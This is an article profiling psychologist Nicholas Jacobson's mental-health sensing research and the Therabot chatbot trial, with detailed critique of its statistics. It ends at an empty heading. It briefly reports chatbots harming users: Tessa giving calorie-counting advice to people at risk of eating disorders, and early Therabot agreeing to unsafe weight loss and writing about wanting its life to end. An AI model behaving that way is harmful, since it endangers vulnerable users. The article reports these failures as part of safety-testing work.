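# Nicholas Jacobson: clinical psychologist and director of Dartmouth's AI and mental health lab

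## Clinical training and a first smartphone app, to 2019

Nicholas Jacobson is a clinical psychologist at Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine, where he directs the AIM HIGH lab (AI and Mental Health: Innovation in Technology Guided Healthcare). His best-known work is Therabot, a chatbot that offers psychotherapy and uses a language model to generate each reply. He was senior author of its first clinical trial, which Dartmouth announced in *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). That year John Moe, host of the podcast Depresh Mode, described the trial as the first of this approach to therapy.

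### The shortage of therapists

Jacobson first expected to treat patients himself, he recalled in *Can Apps Help Solve the Mental Health Crisis?*, a 2024 article in the Dartmouth magazine Vitals. By his account, long waiting lists changed his mind. Nearly every clinic had one, he told the podcast What's Your Problem? in *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), because far more people needed therapy than there were therapists to provide it. He gave this account after building a career in software, but what he did as a student is consistent with it.

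The figures given with this story vary a good deal. In Dartmouth's announcement, Jacobson said there were 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone for every available provider in the United States. A summary of another interview with him, posted by Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health (CTBH), starts from about 35 providers per 100,000 people in the best-supplied American settings. If one person in three has a mental disorder in a given year, those 35 providers face some 33,000 patients, or about 950 each. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), in a story on his trial, cited "some estimates" of one clinician for every 340 people. At the same one-in-three rate, that is about 113 patients per clinician.

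Much of the gap probably comes from who counts as a provider. Counting only psychiatrists and psychologists gives a far smaller workforce than also including counselors and social workers. The choice affects whether another of Jacobson's claims holds. He told the newspaper Dawn that even ten times as many therapists would be too few. Ten times the workforce would leave 160 patients per provider on his own figure and 95 on the figure from the podcast summary, still more than anyone can see in a week. On the radio station's figure it would leave about 11, which one provider could see in a week, so the claim would be wrong.

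The evidence for the shortage does not depend on this calculation. Vitals reported that roughly 122 million Americans live in areas without enough mental health professionals, and that more than 28 million adults have an untreated mental illness. Jacobson also points to a problem that more hiring would not fix. Even patients who have a therapist spend less than 1 percent of their lives with that therapist, and trouble often comes at other times.

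### Penn State

Jacobson earned his doctorate in clinical psychology at Pennsylvania State University under Michelle Newman, whose lab page lists him among her former graduate students. They began publishing together in 2014. Newman writes on that page that she lets her students choose their own topics within anxiety and depression. She was also a natural adviser for a student who liked to write code. Medical Xpress (2015) reported that she had been studying since the early 1990s how computers, and later mobile apps, could prevent and treat anxiety.

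Such programs mostly draw on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a structured treatment in which patients learn to notice and change the habits of thought and behavior that keep their symptoms going. CBT suits software better than most therapies do because much of it consists of lessons and exercises, such as keeping a mood journal, that a program can provide without holding a conversation. Jacobson said on Depresh Mode that researchers had been delivering behavioral advice digitally for about 30 years before Therabot.

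Jacobson's early research examined how anxiety and depression are related. Many people with an anxiety disorder also have depression, and clinicians have long wondered whether the two are separate conditions and which tends to come first. In 2017 Jacobson and Newman published *Anxiety and depression as bidirectional risk factors for one another*, a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. It covered 66 studies that had followed a total of 88,336 people over time.

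Anxiety and depression predicted each other about equally. The correlation was 0.34 between anxiety symptoms and later depressive symptoms, and 0.31 between depressive symptoms and later anxiety symptoms, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Jacobson and Newman judged this difference too small to matter in the clinic. For diagnosed disorders they used odds ratios, which compare the odds of a later illness in people with and without an earlier one. The ratio was 2.77 from anxiety to depression and 2.73 from depression to anxiety. If 10 in 100 people without an anxiety disorder later developed depression, a ratio of 2.77 would mean that about 24 in 100 people with one did.

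Unlike the other anxiety disorders, two were predicted by depression more strongly than they predicted it. The odds ratios were 6.05 for later social anxiety disorder and 2.93 for later specific phobia (fear of one particular thing, such as heights). Contrary to earlier reviews, Jacobson and Newman suggested that depression may be an early stage of these two disorders.

Jacobson concluded that anxiety and depression are different disorders and that each raises the risk of the other, according to a Massachusetts General Hospital profile from the end of his doctorate. The correlations alone do not establish that the disorders are different, because a single condition measured twice some months apart would also correlate imperfectly with itself. The uneven result for social anxiety is harder to explain if there is only one condition. "Risk" here means that one comes before the other more often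 than expected by chance. The studies were observational, so a third factor, such as a bereavement or a bad childhood, could cause both.

The paper won a dissertation award from FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies. According to the hospital's profile, another finding, that the links between anxiety and depression were strongest over short periods, led Jacobson to later collect data in daily life with smartphones.

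*Temporal reciprocal relationships among anxiety, depression, and posttraumatic stress disorder*, a 2023 study of people who had lost a family member in intensive care, confirmed the two-way link between anxiety and depression between one and three months after the death. By six months, the link ran only from depression to anxiety. This suggests that the length of the interval may matter, but the study cannot show that it does, because grief itself changes over those months.

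### Finding the right delay

If anxiety and depression affect each other over hours or days, a yearly questionnaire will miss most of that interaction. Researchers need intensive longitudinal data, meaning many measurements of the same person taken close together. They usually collect these data through ecological momentary assessment, in which people answer a few short questions on their phones several times a day.

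If a student's phone records nervousness and heart rate from morning to night, researchers must decide whether to compare each nervousness rating with the heart rate from the same moment, an hour later or the next morning. A wrong choice can hide a real link. In *The Differential Time-Varying Effect Model (DTVEM)*, published in 2019, Jacobson, Chow and Newman presented a tool for finding the delay, or lag, at which one measurement best predicts another. They argued that the standard ways of searching for lags across a group of people were badly underpowered, meaning likely to miss real lags.

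DTVEM works in two stages (Bhattacharya, 2026, *DTVEM-RE*). In the first, exploratory stage, the program pairs measurements with earlier ones at many delays and estimates how strongly the earlier value predicts the later one. It then plots these strengths as a smooth curve against the delay, making few assumptions about the curve's shape. If the 95 percent confidence band around a peak or valley excludes zero, that delay becomes a candidate.

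The second stage puts only the candidates into one model, a vector autoregression, which predicts each measurement from earlier values of itself and the others. Because all the lags are in the same equation, each coefficient shows how much that lag adds to the prediction given the others.

An invented example shows why the second stage is worth the trouble. People keep a diary in which they score poor sleep (P) and low mood (L) once a day, and the researcher puts both scores on a common scale. In stage one, poor sleep predicts low mood one day later with a strength of 0.30, two days later with 0.15 and three days later with 0.075. The confidence band extends 0.10 to either side. It excludes zero at one day and at two days but not at three, so the lags of one and two days go forward. Stage two then fits this equation for each day t:

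$$L_t = a\,L_{t-1} + b_1 P_{t-1} + b_2 P_{t-2} + e_t$$

Here e is the part of the day's mood that the diary data cannot predict. Suppose that half of one day's low mood carries over into the next (a = 0.5), and that one night's sleep does not predict the next night's. The one-day link then produces a two-day link of 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15, which is all that stage one found at two days. Stage two therefore estimates b₁ at about 0.30 and b₂ at about zero. Low mood follows the bad night and then lingers, but sleep has no separate, delayed link with mood. If b₂ had stayed well above zero, there would be a delayed link, and a researcher who looked only at the day before would have missed it.

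Jacobson and colleagues tested DTVEM on real data about nervousness and heart rate in undergraduates, and on simulated data with gaps, where they knew the right answer and could check that the method found it. Jacobson also released it as a standalone package for the statistical language R, according to the Geisel School of Medicine. Other groups used it too, in one case for a question much like the invented one. *The temporal dynamics of sleep disturbance and psychopathology in psychosis* applied DTVEM to a year of daily diaries to estimate the lags between sleep and symptoms such as paranoia.

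DTVEM finds one set of lags for the whole group, a limit its inventors acknowledged. If poor sleep affects one person the next day and another after three days, the pattern it finds may fit neither. That is a drawback in a tool for studying how individuals differ. Researchers also usually count lags in prompts rather than hours, a rougher approximation that treats the gap between the last prompt at night and the first in the morning the same as a four-hour gap in the afternoon.

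Bhattacharya, who is also at Geisel, built a version of DTVEM that gives each person separate coefficients and tested it on 40 outpatients with anxiety, depression or both, who had answered questions four times a day for about a month. It predicted their next answers modestly better than the four alternatives. Bhattacharya also reports that the estimated spread between people was clearly above zero at every lag, but the model allows only positive values for the spread, so this is limited evidence that people differ. How much DTVEM loses in practice by treating everyone alike is still fairly uncertain.

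### Mood Triggers

While doing this research, Jacobson also wrote an app called Mood Triggers as a side project in graduate school. He had written code for fun since childhood. He started the app in 2012, according to Vitals, and What's Your Problem? gives its release year as 2015.

Mood Triggers measured users' anxiety and depression by asking how they were feeling, and tracked their sleep, their steps and how much they went out. Some of the tracking used passive sensing, which means collecting data from a phone or wearable without asking the person to do anything. The app then told users which of these factors were associated with their better and worse days. Jacobson gives the example of someone who learns that their bad days are the ones they spend alone, and decides to get out more. The app also offered some CBT through short videos and questions, and encouraged exercise, journaling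 and planning time for things the user enjoyed.

The feedback has the same problem as the research. If someone feels low on days at home, staying home may have caused the low mood, or the low mood may have kept them in. The app's name therefore implies a little more than a correlation can show. Going out more is worth trying either way, and a CBT therapist would recommend it without any data.

Jacobson and S. Bhattacharya (not the DTVEM-RE author) later used Mood Triggers for research as well. In *Digital biomarkers of anxiety disorder symptom changes*, 32 undergraduates who had screened positive for generalized anxiety disorder or social anxiety disorder installed the app. For a week, they answered hourly questions about their anxiety and what they were avoiding, while the app collected data on light, social contact, location and heart rate. It used their GPS position to determine the type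 of place they were in and the weather.

Jacobson told What's Your Problem? that around 50,000 people in more than 100 countries had installed the app. He said he had reached more people in that one year than he could have treated in a whole career as a psychologist. An early biography from the Geisel School of Medicine gives the same totals for his "smartphone applications" in the plural, so Mood Triggers may not account for all the installations.

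The comparison is safe as a claim about reach. A therapist who takes on 50 new patients a year for 40 years treats 2,000 people, and Mood Triggers would exceed that even if 19 in 20 people who installed it never opened it again. But Jacobson made a stronger claim when he told Vitals that he had "treated" more people than a career would have allowed. Installing an app is not the same as being treated, and the number of installations doesn't measure how many people kept using the app or whether they got better.

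Jacobson also cites messages from users, many of whom said that they had learned about themselves and that the app helped them manage their symptoms. But people who like an app are the most likely to write to its maker. People also tend to install a mood app when they feel bad, and many would have felt better some weeks later without it. Only a comparison with similar people who did not have the app could separate its effect from this improvement, and neither the installations nor the messages provide that comparison.

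### Boston

Jacobson left Penn State for a clinical fellowship at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School, which he began after defending his dissertation but before formally receiving his degree. He stayed for a postdoctoral fellowship. Several of his 2019 publications concern digital phenotyping, the use of data from phones and wearables to measure or predict a person's mental health. In one, he and the psychologists Hilary Weingarden and Sabine Wilhelm applied it to the severity of depression. In another, he and C. M. O'Cleirigh applied it to worry and pain in people living with HIV. He moved from Boston to Dartmouth to become an assistant professor at CTBH.

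## The Dartmouth lab, its research and its people

Jacobson moved to Dartmouth in 2019, the year his new lab began work on Therabot. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health announced his appointment as assistant professor of biomedical data science, which applies statistics and computing to medical data, with a secondary post in psychiatry. Dartmouth's *Nicholas C. Jacobson* also lists an adjunct post in computer science. HCPLive still listed him as an assistant professor in February 2024, and he has since become an associate professor. He is a psychologist, not a physician, though reporters sometimes call him a psychiatrist, probably because of his post in that department.

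### The center and the lab

CTBH, the center Jacobson joined, has studied digital treatments for behavioral health problems since 2011. Its founding director, Lisa Marsch, specializes in technology for treating addiction. According to LearningWell's *Digital Wellbeing at Dartmouth*, she is known for a mobile program that became the first "prescription digital therapeutic" (software prescribed as a treatment) authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration.

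Besides running the AIM HIGH lab, Jacobson directs the Treatment Development and Evaluation Core, a research unit of the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health (CTBH), according to the center's *Nicholas C. Jacobson, PhD*. The lab and the center share some staff. The Jacobson Lab's *Meet the Team* (2023), last updated in May 2026, lists a software engineer employed at CTBH and a research coordinator who also works for the center and for a national network of addiction trials.

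Michael Heinz, the lab's psychiatrist, was first author of the Therabot trial. He works with Jacobson on measuring and treating mental illness, and also sees patients at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center and at a practice in Hanover. Tess Griffin, who has a doctorate in bioinformatics, directs research projects for the lab. Yinzhou Wang is a research associate interested in chatbots and in adapting digital treatments to different cultures. Griffin and Wang were also co-authors on the trial.

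Three more of the trial's authors had already worked with Jacobson on other studies. Daniel Mackin worked on the lab's depression research. Sukanya Bhattacharya co-wrote the Mood Triggers study of anxious undergraduates with Jacobson. In 2023, she and Brianna Trudeau worked with Heinz and Jacobson to test a general-purpose AI model's knowledge of mental health and whether its answers were biased.

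The computer scientist Andrew Campbell has his own research group at Dartmouth and supplies much of the phone-sensing expertise. His StudentLife study, published in 2014, followed 48 Dartmouth undergraduates through a ten-week term with an app that estimated measures such as time spent in conversation. Campbell, Marsch, Heinz and Jacobson lead Evergreen, a wellbeing app for Dartmouth students.

### From sensor data to a prediction

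Much of the lab's research is digital phenotyping. Jacobson wants to know when a person's symptoms are about to get worse so that an app can offer help at that moment, which researchers call a just-in-time adaptive intervention. Monthly appointments can't provide this, and neither can questionnaires that people fill in only after they feel bad.

In the lab's depression study, participants wear a Garmin watch and install an app on an Android phone. Together, the devices record steps, sleep, screen time, calls and texts, and how long the phone's microphone detects conversation. They also record heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, which researchers use as a sign of how well someone is regulating emotion.

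The researchers can't learn how the person feels from any of this, so they have to ask. Three times a day, the app prompts participants to fill in the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question survey scored from 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more counts as depression. *Time2Lang* (Pillai, Spathis and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants earned $1 for each survey and a $50 bonus for completing more than 90 percent of them, so someone who answered every prompt for 90 days would earn $320. Paid participants probably provide much better data than ordinary users would.

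The researchers then reduce the raw readings to "features", numbers that summarize a stretch of data, such as average movement or how much movement varies. A program looks for the combination of features that best matches the symptom reports. The researchers test the model on reports left out of training, because a flexible enough model can match its training data almost perfectly and still be useless on new data.

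Researchers can train one model for everybody or a separate one for each person. Suppose Ana's anxiety averages 60 out of 100 when she is alone and 30 when she is with friends, while Ben's averages 30 alone and 60 with friends. If both report equally often from each setting, their combined average is 45 in both, so a shared model given only the setting will predict the same anxiety whether people are alone or with friends. Separate models can capture the opposite patterns in Ana and Ben, but each has far less data to learn from.

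Jacobson and Bhattacharya took the personal approach in their week-long study of 32 undergraduates. They used deep learning, a method that passes data through many layers of adjustable calculations, to predict later anxiety from phone sensor data. The participants supplied 2,007 reports, about 63 each. The app measured heart rate from video of a fingertip taken with the phone's rear camera, so this part of the data collection was not entirely passive.

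Across all participants, the models accounted for 75 percent of the variation in symptoms. A model that had learned only each person's usual level would already account for much of that, because some people are more anxious than others all week. The models accounted for an average of 39 percent of the hour-to-hour variation within each person, which is the more important figure for the lab's purpose.

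This is a good result for something as changeable as anxiety, and it is the best evidence here that sensors can track a person's symptoms over a day. Being indoors was consistently among the location features most strongly associated with worse symptoms. But 63 reports from one week is very little data for a deep learning model, and one week of a student's life may not resemble the next. If the week included an exam, for example, the model may have fit patterns specific to it. We can't tell from the study whether the models would still have worked a month later.

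### One model for everyone

In *Digital phenotyping of generalized anxiety disorder*, Jacobson and Feng (2022) used a single model for a larger group. Generalized anxiety disorder involves chronic worry that is hard to control. Their data came from a US national health survey in 2003 and 2004, in which adults aged 20 to 39 were asked to wear a motion sensor on the hip for a week, except in bed and in water. An interviewer also asked them about their worries over the previous year.

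Jacobson and Feng calculated features of each person's movements, such as the average, the variability and how well earlier movement predicted later movement. They trained 100 smaller models on different features and combined the models. To test the result, they divided the people into four groups, trained on three and predicted the symptoms of the fourth, repeating this until they had tested on every group.

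The correlation between predicted and actual severity was 0.51, so the predictions accounted for about a quarter of the variation in severity between people. The model did better at identifying people with elevated symptoms, defined as more than one standard deviation above average. Given one person with elevated symptoms and one without, it gave the first a higher risk score about 89 percent of the time. At the best cutoff, it identified 70 percent of the people with elevated symptoms and correctly ruled out 95.5 percent of the others.

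The risk score correlated only weakly (0.19) with the severity of depression, so it was not just measuring general distress. It was most closely related to irritability, trouble controlling worry and restlessness. A motion sensor would be expected to detect restlessness. The score had no significant relation to having several different worries. Jacobson and Feng warned against using it alone for diagnosis.

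Even a model this accurate would raise many false alarms as a screening tool. Jacobson and Feng cite estimates that 1.6 to 5 percent of Americans have the disorder at some point in their lives. If 30 of 1,000 people had it and the model worked as well on them as it did on people with elevated symptoms, it would catch 21 and miss 9. It would also flag about 44 of the other 970, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. The true figures may be worse, because the researchers chose the cutoff that worked best on the same people they used to measure the model's accuracy.

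The researchers also had to leave out more than half of the 593 people who took part in both the interview and the movement study, because only 264 wore the sensor for at least half the week. People may be more willing to wear a watch, and most already carry a phone. *Digital Biomarkers of Social Anxiety Severity* (Jacobson, Summers and Wilhelm, 2020), an earlier study of 59 people, used phone sensor data to predict the severity of social anxiety. The predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with actual severity, and movement patterns were more useful to the model than calls or texts.

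"Predict" also has a weaker meaning in the 2022 study than in the study of undergraduates. The interviews covered the year before, so the model was estimating symptoms people already had, not forecasting who would get worse.

### The federal depression study

In its largest sensing project, the lab tried to make such forecasts for depression. The National Institute of Mental Health funded the project from August 2020 to May 2025, with Jacobson as principal investigator and Campbell on the staff. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, the researchers planned to follow 300 adults for 90 days each, a nationally representative group of people seeking treatment for major depression. They would compare models for individual patients with models for subtypes of patients and for the whole group.

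This plan was based on two ideas. Depression can involve more than 1,000 combinations of symptoms, so two patients with the same diagnosis may have little in common, and most changes in symptoms happen over hours. If the models worked, an app could offer help just before a patient's mood fell.

MoodCapture, the best-known app from Jacobson's work with Campbell on depression, looks for signs of depression in photographs of the user. In Dartmouth's *In the Face of Depression* (2025), Campbell recalled noticing that front-facing phone cameras had become much better since 2013. Three times a day, participants answered a short survey while the app took a burst of five photos. The team collected more than 125,000 photos from 177 people with major depression and analyzed their faces and surroundings, including the lighting and nearby objects.

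Dartmouth's *Phone App Uses AI to Detect Depression From Facial Cues* (2024) gives the app's accuracy as 75 percent and describes it as reliably detecting the onset of depression before the user notices. The study does not support the second claim because everyone in it already had a diagnosis, so the app was distinguishing their worse moments from their better ones. To test whether it can detect a first episode, researchers would have to follow healthy people until some of them became depressed.

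The 75 percent accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how often the participants were depressed. In the project's watch data, 68 percent of days counted as depressed, so a program that always answered "depressed" would have been right 68 percent of the time. The proportion may have been different in the photo data.

Pillai and colleagues, including Jacobson, Campbell and Heinz, avoided this problem by using a measure on which guessing scores 0.50 however common depression is. They tried to tell depressed days from other days using only the steps the watch recorded each minute. The data covered 17,251 days from 256 people, and they tested the model on people whose data had not been used to train it. It scored 0.57, barely better than chance. The hip-sensor model for anxiety had scored 0.89 on the same measure, but it had the easier task of telling people apart using a week of data.

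In that 2025 study, the researchers mainly wanted to find a better way to give sensor data to a language model. When they wrote out the step counts as text, the language model scored 0.49, no better than guessing. They then used another AI model, trained on data that change over time, to summarize the steps, and trained a small network to translate the summary into a form the language model could use. That produced the score of 0.57, but the summarizing model scored 0.56 without any language model. The poor result probably has more to do with step counts than with the software, since either depression or rain can keep a person from walking much.

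In *Interindividual differences in digital phenotypes of major depressive disorder* (2026), Lampe, Collins and colleagues used more of the sensors to study 297 people with depression for 90 days. They looked for groups with similar patterns of sleep, activity, heart rate variability, screen time and social contact, and found two or three, depending on the analysis. The largest group had moderate and fairly steady levels on every measure. People in the others had shorter and less regular sleep, more time awake at night, lower heart rate variability and less social contact. These differences were closely related to how much trouble people had at work and in their social lives.

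This partly supports the idea that depression takes different forms that sensors can distinguish. But Lampe and colleagues had no comparison group without depression, so they could not tell how far any of these patterns departed from normal. The project also aimed to predict when a particular patient's mood would fall, and the groups do not show this.

Other researchers have struggled with the same problem. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression*, a systematic review of work published from 2012 to 2022, found only nine studies that followed people with diagnosed depression continuously for at least 12 weeks. Researchers managed to distinguish worsening, relapse and recovery in just one of them.

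Jacobson has planned a trial that could show whether this kind of monitoring helps patients. BiotechHunter lists it as *Remote Evaluation and Alerting for Collaborative Health (REACH) in Depression*, with a planned enrollment of 320, running from November 2025 to November 2029. In the first phase, 120 people would use Mood Triggers while the researchers tried to detect relapses from the past month's data, according to Syfrah. In the second, the researchers would randomly assign people to the app or to no app and follow them for six months after discharge. Only the second phase would show whether the app makes a difference, because a model could predict relapse quite well without helping patients if nobody knew what to do with the warning.

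Better predictions may also require more intrusive data. A location history, a record of conversations or a photo taken at home can reveal far more than a step count, including about people who never agreed to take part. *FacePsy (2024)*, a paper on a rival system, raises the risk of sending face images to outside servers and cites MoodCapture as an example. The FacePsy system processes images on the phone itself. The paper also points out that the MoodCapture team had not released its software or data, which makes the results harder for others to check. Privacy is a good reason to withhold the photos, but a weaker one for withholding the software.

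### Tessa

Jacobson has also worked on prevention programs, including Tessa, a chatbot for women at high risk of an eating disorder. The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and her colleagues already had an online prevention program, and it worked better when a human moderator encouraged users and gave them feedback. But moderators are expensive, she told MDedge, so the team wanted to see whether a chatbot could do part of the moderators' job.

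Tessa was a rule-based chatbot. The team wrote its replies in advance, and fixed rules determined which one a user saw. A generative chatbot uses a language model to compose each reply, so it can respond to messages its designers never expected, but they can't read all its possible replies beforehand. The designers of a rule-based chatbot can check every reply, though a safe one may still appear in the wrong context. For instance, a program that answers "Well done!" whenever a user reports reaching a goal may congratulate someone for skipping meals.

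The team tested Tessa in a randomized controlled trial, published as *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention (2021)*, with Jacobson as the last of its ten authors. They assigned 352 women to the chatbot and 348 to a waitlist, with an average age of 21. The team encouraged women in the chatbot group to have two conversations a week. HMP Global Learning Network (2022) reported that concerns about weight and body shape had fallen further in the chatbot group after three and six months. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The two groups did not differ in how much they had stopped treating thinness as an ideal, the other risk factor the team had hoped to change.

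A small benefit can still be worthwhile if a program costs little to offer to thousands of people. The result is less certain because the women on the waitlist knew they were getting nothing yet. Some of the difference may have come from the attention and encouragement, which another program could also have provided.

The team described Tessa's faults in a separate paper, *The challenges in designing a prevention chatbot for eating disorders* (2022), which Jacobson also co-wrote. They read more than 50,000 comments from about 2,400 users to find where the chatbot had answered badly. Most often, a user had written something the team had not anticipated, and Tessa had no suitable reply. The team wrote new replies and found ways to steer users around the gaps, but concluded that a rule-based chatbot was best limited to providing information and simple conversation.

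The National Eating Disorders Association, an American nonprofit, later offered Tessa to the public, using software run by a company called Cass. In May 2023 the association took the chatbot down after users reported that it had given them advice on losing weight, including counting calories, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Cass's chief executive said the company had added a generative question-and-answer feature in a 2022 upgrade. The association said Cass had never told it about the change and that it would not have approved it. The women in the trial had used the earlier, scripted version, so the trial provided no evidence that the upgraded one was safe.

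## Building and testing Therabot, 2019 to 2025

Jacobson and Heinz began work on Therabot in 2019, about three years before ChatGPT came out. They wanted a chatbot that could respond to whatever a patient brought up, which a scripted program like Tessa could not do. On Depresh Mode, Jacobson gave the example of someone who drinks at parties to dull their social anxiety. A therapist would address the drinking and the anxiety together, but a program with a module for each treats them as separate problems.

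A language model learns from a huge amount of text to predict which words come next. To get one to respond like a therapist, the team used fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples. They needed three attempts to find the right examples. The account of those attempts comes almost entirely from Jacobson.

### Three sets of training data

Jacobson describes trying out the early versions with the same message: "I'm feeling depressed. What should I do?"

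The team had trained the first version on hundreds of thousands of conversations from internet forums where people with mental health problems support one another. They chose forums partly for the amount of text and partly because studies had linked such groups to better mental health, for instance among cancer survivors. But the model replied, in Jacobson's paraphrase on What's Your Problem?, that it felt depressed every day, struggled to get out of bed and just wanted its life "to be over." It had learned to write like another patient on a forum, where people often respond to a post about depression by describing their own, which may help the first person feel less alone.

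For the second version, the team used dialogue from thousands of training videos in which therapists treat real patients or actors. This model answered the same message with "mm-hmm." If the user kept going, within about five turns it would often trace their problems to their mother or their parents in general, even though the user had not mentioned them. In a therapist's office, "mm-hmm" comes with a nod and encourages the patient to go on, but it is useless in a chat window. Similarly, a therapist may have good reason to make a remark about parents after hearing about a patient's childhood, but the model had probably learned to make such remarks without that reason. The team's clinicians found only about one reply in ten acceptable, meaning both personal to the user and clinically appropriate.

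The team then wrote its own examples. Researchers who test a psychotherapy usually set it out in a manual, session by session, so that different therapists deliver the same treatment. The team went chapter by chapter through manuals for treatments that had worked in randomized trials, picking out the techniques that would suit a chat. For each dialogue, they invented a patient with a problem and a personality and wrote both sides of the conversation. A second team member reviewed every dialogue before the team trained the model on it.

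One of these techniques is behavioral activation, which helps people return to activities they have dropped. In a dialogue based on it, the reply to the test message might be a question about what the person has stopped doing lately, followed by help planning one small activity for the next day. The team had also found that users would not tolerate a long assessment that gave them nothing in return, so Therabot starts working on a problem early.

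By about the middle of 2022, the team, which was grading its own work, rated roughly nine in ten replies as what they wanted. Jacobson concluded that the problem had been the data, not the models. He is probably right about the data, because the first two failures so closely matched the material used for training. But language models also improved during the years this work took, so the new dialogues may not account for the whole rise from one in ten to nine in ten.

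Accounts differ on who wrote the dialogues. On Depresh Mode, Jacobson called the writers "experts", but he said on What's Your Problem? that they included postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and undergraduates. The trial's registry entry, reproduced in Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, credits research assistants. Psychiatric News (2025) reported that the team included a board-certified psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist. Students and assistants most likely did much of the writing, with guidance from clinicians.

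By the team's count, more than 100 people spent over 100,000 hours on Therabot in about five and a half years. That is about 50 years of full-time work for one person.

### Fine-tuned or trained from scratch

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025) describes the model as "fine-tuned on expert-curated mental health dialogues," a phrase quoted in National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Valley News (2026) reported Heinz as saying that the team had trained its own model from scratch, but that is not true of the version in the trial. The team did create its dialogues from scratch, which may explain the confusion, or Heinz may have meant a later version.

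The Therabot team started from two models, Falcon-7B and LLaMA 2-70B, according to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Other organizations had already trained both models on general text. "7B" and "70B" are their approximate sizes in billions of weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what a model writes.

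The team adapted them with a method called QLoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If W is a grid of original weights, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where B and A are two much thinner grids, and only B and A change during training. Suppose W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, so it holds a million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold just 16,000. The method also stores W in compressed form to save memory. This makes it practical for a university lab to adapt a model that it could never afford to train.

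Fine-tuning in this way changes how a model tends to respond, but the model keeps most of what it learned before, including things its new owners would rather it didn't use. Both of these models came out in 2023, so the score of nine in ten belongs to an earlier model, which Jacobson describes as tiny by today's standards, and not to the one that patients used. Dartmouth reported that this score gave the team confidence to go ahead with a trial.

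### Looking for dangerous replies

The team spent about two years on safety before the trial. They tried to get Therabot to agree with things that would make a patient worse, and whenever they succeeded, they wrote new training dialogues to correct it. They repeated this until they stopped finding such failures.

Jacobson's main example is a user who tells a chatbot that they want to lose weight. The chatbot will generally try to help, even if the user is already dangerously thin. Early versions of Therabot made this mistake, which also ended Tessa's public run in 2023. The team also raised the ethics of suicide with Therabot, writing as a user who believed that suffering gave them the right to end their life, and checked that the replies did not strengthen suicidal intent.

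This kind of testing finds only the failures that somebody thinks to look for, so the team added a separate model that checks messages for signs of a crisis. When it flags one, a flashing button connects the user to 911, the 988 crisis line or the Crisis Text Line. Hepburn explains in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* that a staff member also calls or texts the user.

Therabot continues the conversation even if the user ignores the button and won't call. Jacobson told Hepburn that he would much rather people kept something they were already willing to use. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe another developer's system that stops using its language model when a user mentions suicide or self-harm and shows prewritten text about crisis lines. The prewritten text is more predictable, but it may end the only conversation the person was willing to have. There is a reasonable case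 for either design, and the trial could not settle which is better. It excluded people being treated for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to a copy of the registry record on Syfrah.

The team also tried to keep users from mistaking Therabot for a person. They chose the name partly for this reason and gave the chatbot a cartoon robot avatar. When a user asks whether it is a real therapist, it answers that it is not.

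### The trial

The trial began in March 2024 and enrolled 210 adults from across the United States through Facebook and Instagram ads. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist, a comparison group that gets the treatment only after the trial ends. People on the waitlist were free to find other treatment in the meantime.

The participants qualified by their scores on questionnaires. High scores make a diagnosis more likely, but nobody had to confirm it in an interview. One group was at high risk of an eating disorder but did not necessarily have one. Dartmouth's announcement nonetheless describes the participants as "diagnosed" with major depressive disorder, generalized anxiety disorder or an eating disorder.

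The researchers placed each person in one of the three groups, but many had more than one problem. At the start, 142 of the 210 people met the threshold for depression, 116 for anxiety and 89 for eating disorder risk.

For four weeks, the app prompted the Therabot group once a day to start a conversation. They could then keep using it for another four weeks without prompts. Both groups filled in the questionnaires at the start, after four weeks and after eight. Seven people dropped out, very few for a study of an app.

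After four weeks, scores on the PHQ-9, the depression survey used in the lab's sensor research, had fallen by an average of 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 in the waitlist group. After eight weeks, the average drops were 7.93 and 4.22 points. The Therabot group's scores had fallen by about 3.5 points more at four weeks and 3.7 more at eight.

Researchers usually divide such a difference by the spread of scores to get an effect size, which lets them compare results from different scales. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The changes in depression scores had a standard deviation of about 6 points, so simple division gives an effect size of about 0.6 at both times. Heinz and colleagues reported larger values, 0.85 and 0.90, from a statistical model.

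The published effect sizes for anxiety were 0.84 at four weeks and 0.79 at eight, and those for weight concerns were 0.82 and 0.63. These estimates are imprecise because each comes from only part of the sample. The 95 percent confidence interval for weight concerns at eight weeks runs from 0.07, a negligible effect, to 1.18, a very large one. The trial provides good evidence that people given Therabot improved more than people on the waitlist, but much weaker evidence about the size of the difference.

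### The 51 percent figure

Dartmouth's announcement led with how much Therabot users had improved since the start of the trial. Their depression symptoms fell by 51 percent, their anxiety symptoms by 31 percent, and their concerns about body image and weight by 19 percent. These figures don't account for the waitlist group, which also improved.

If the Therabot group's 7.93-point fall in depression scores was a 51 percent reduction, the group must have started at around 15.5, which fits Jacobson's description of them as moderately to severely depressed. If the waitlist group started at the same level, its 4.22-point fall was about 27 percent. More than half of the Therabot group's improvement would then have happened without Therabot, leaving a difference of about 24 percentage points.

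As with the users of Mood Triggers, many participants probably signed up at a low point and would have improved anyway. A fall of five points on the PHQ-9 is enough for a patient to notice. The Therabot group's average fall was larger than that at both checks, and the waitlist group's was close to it by the eighth week.

### Use and attachment

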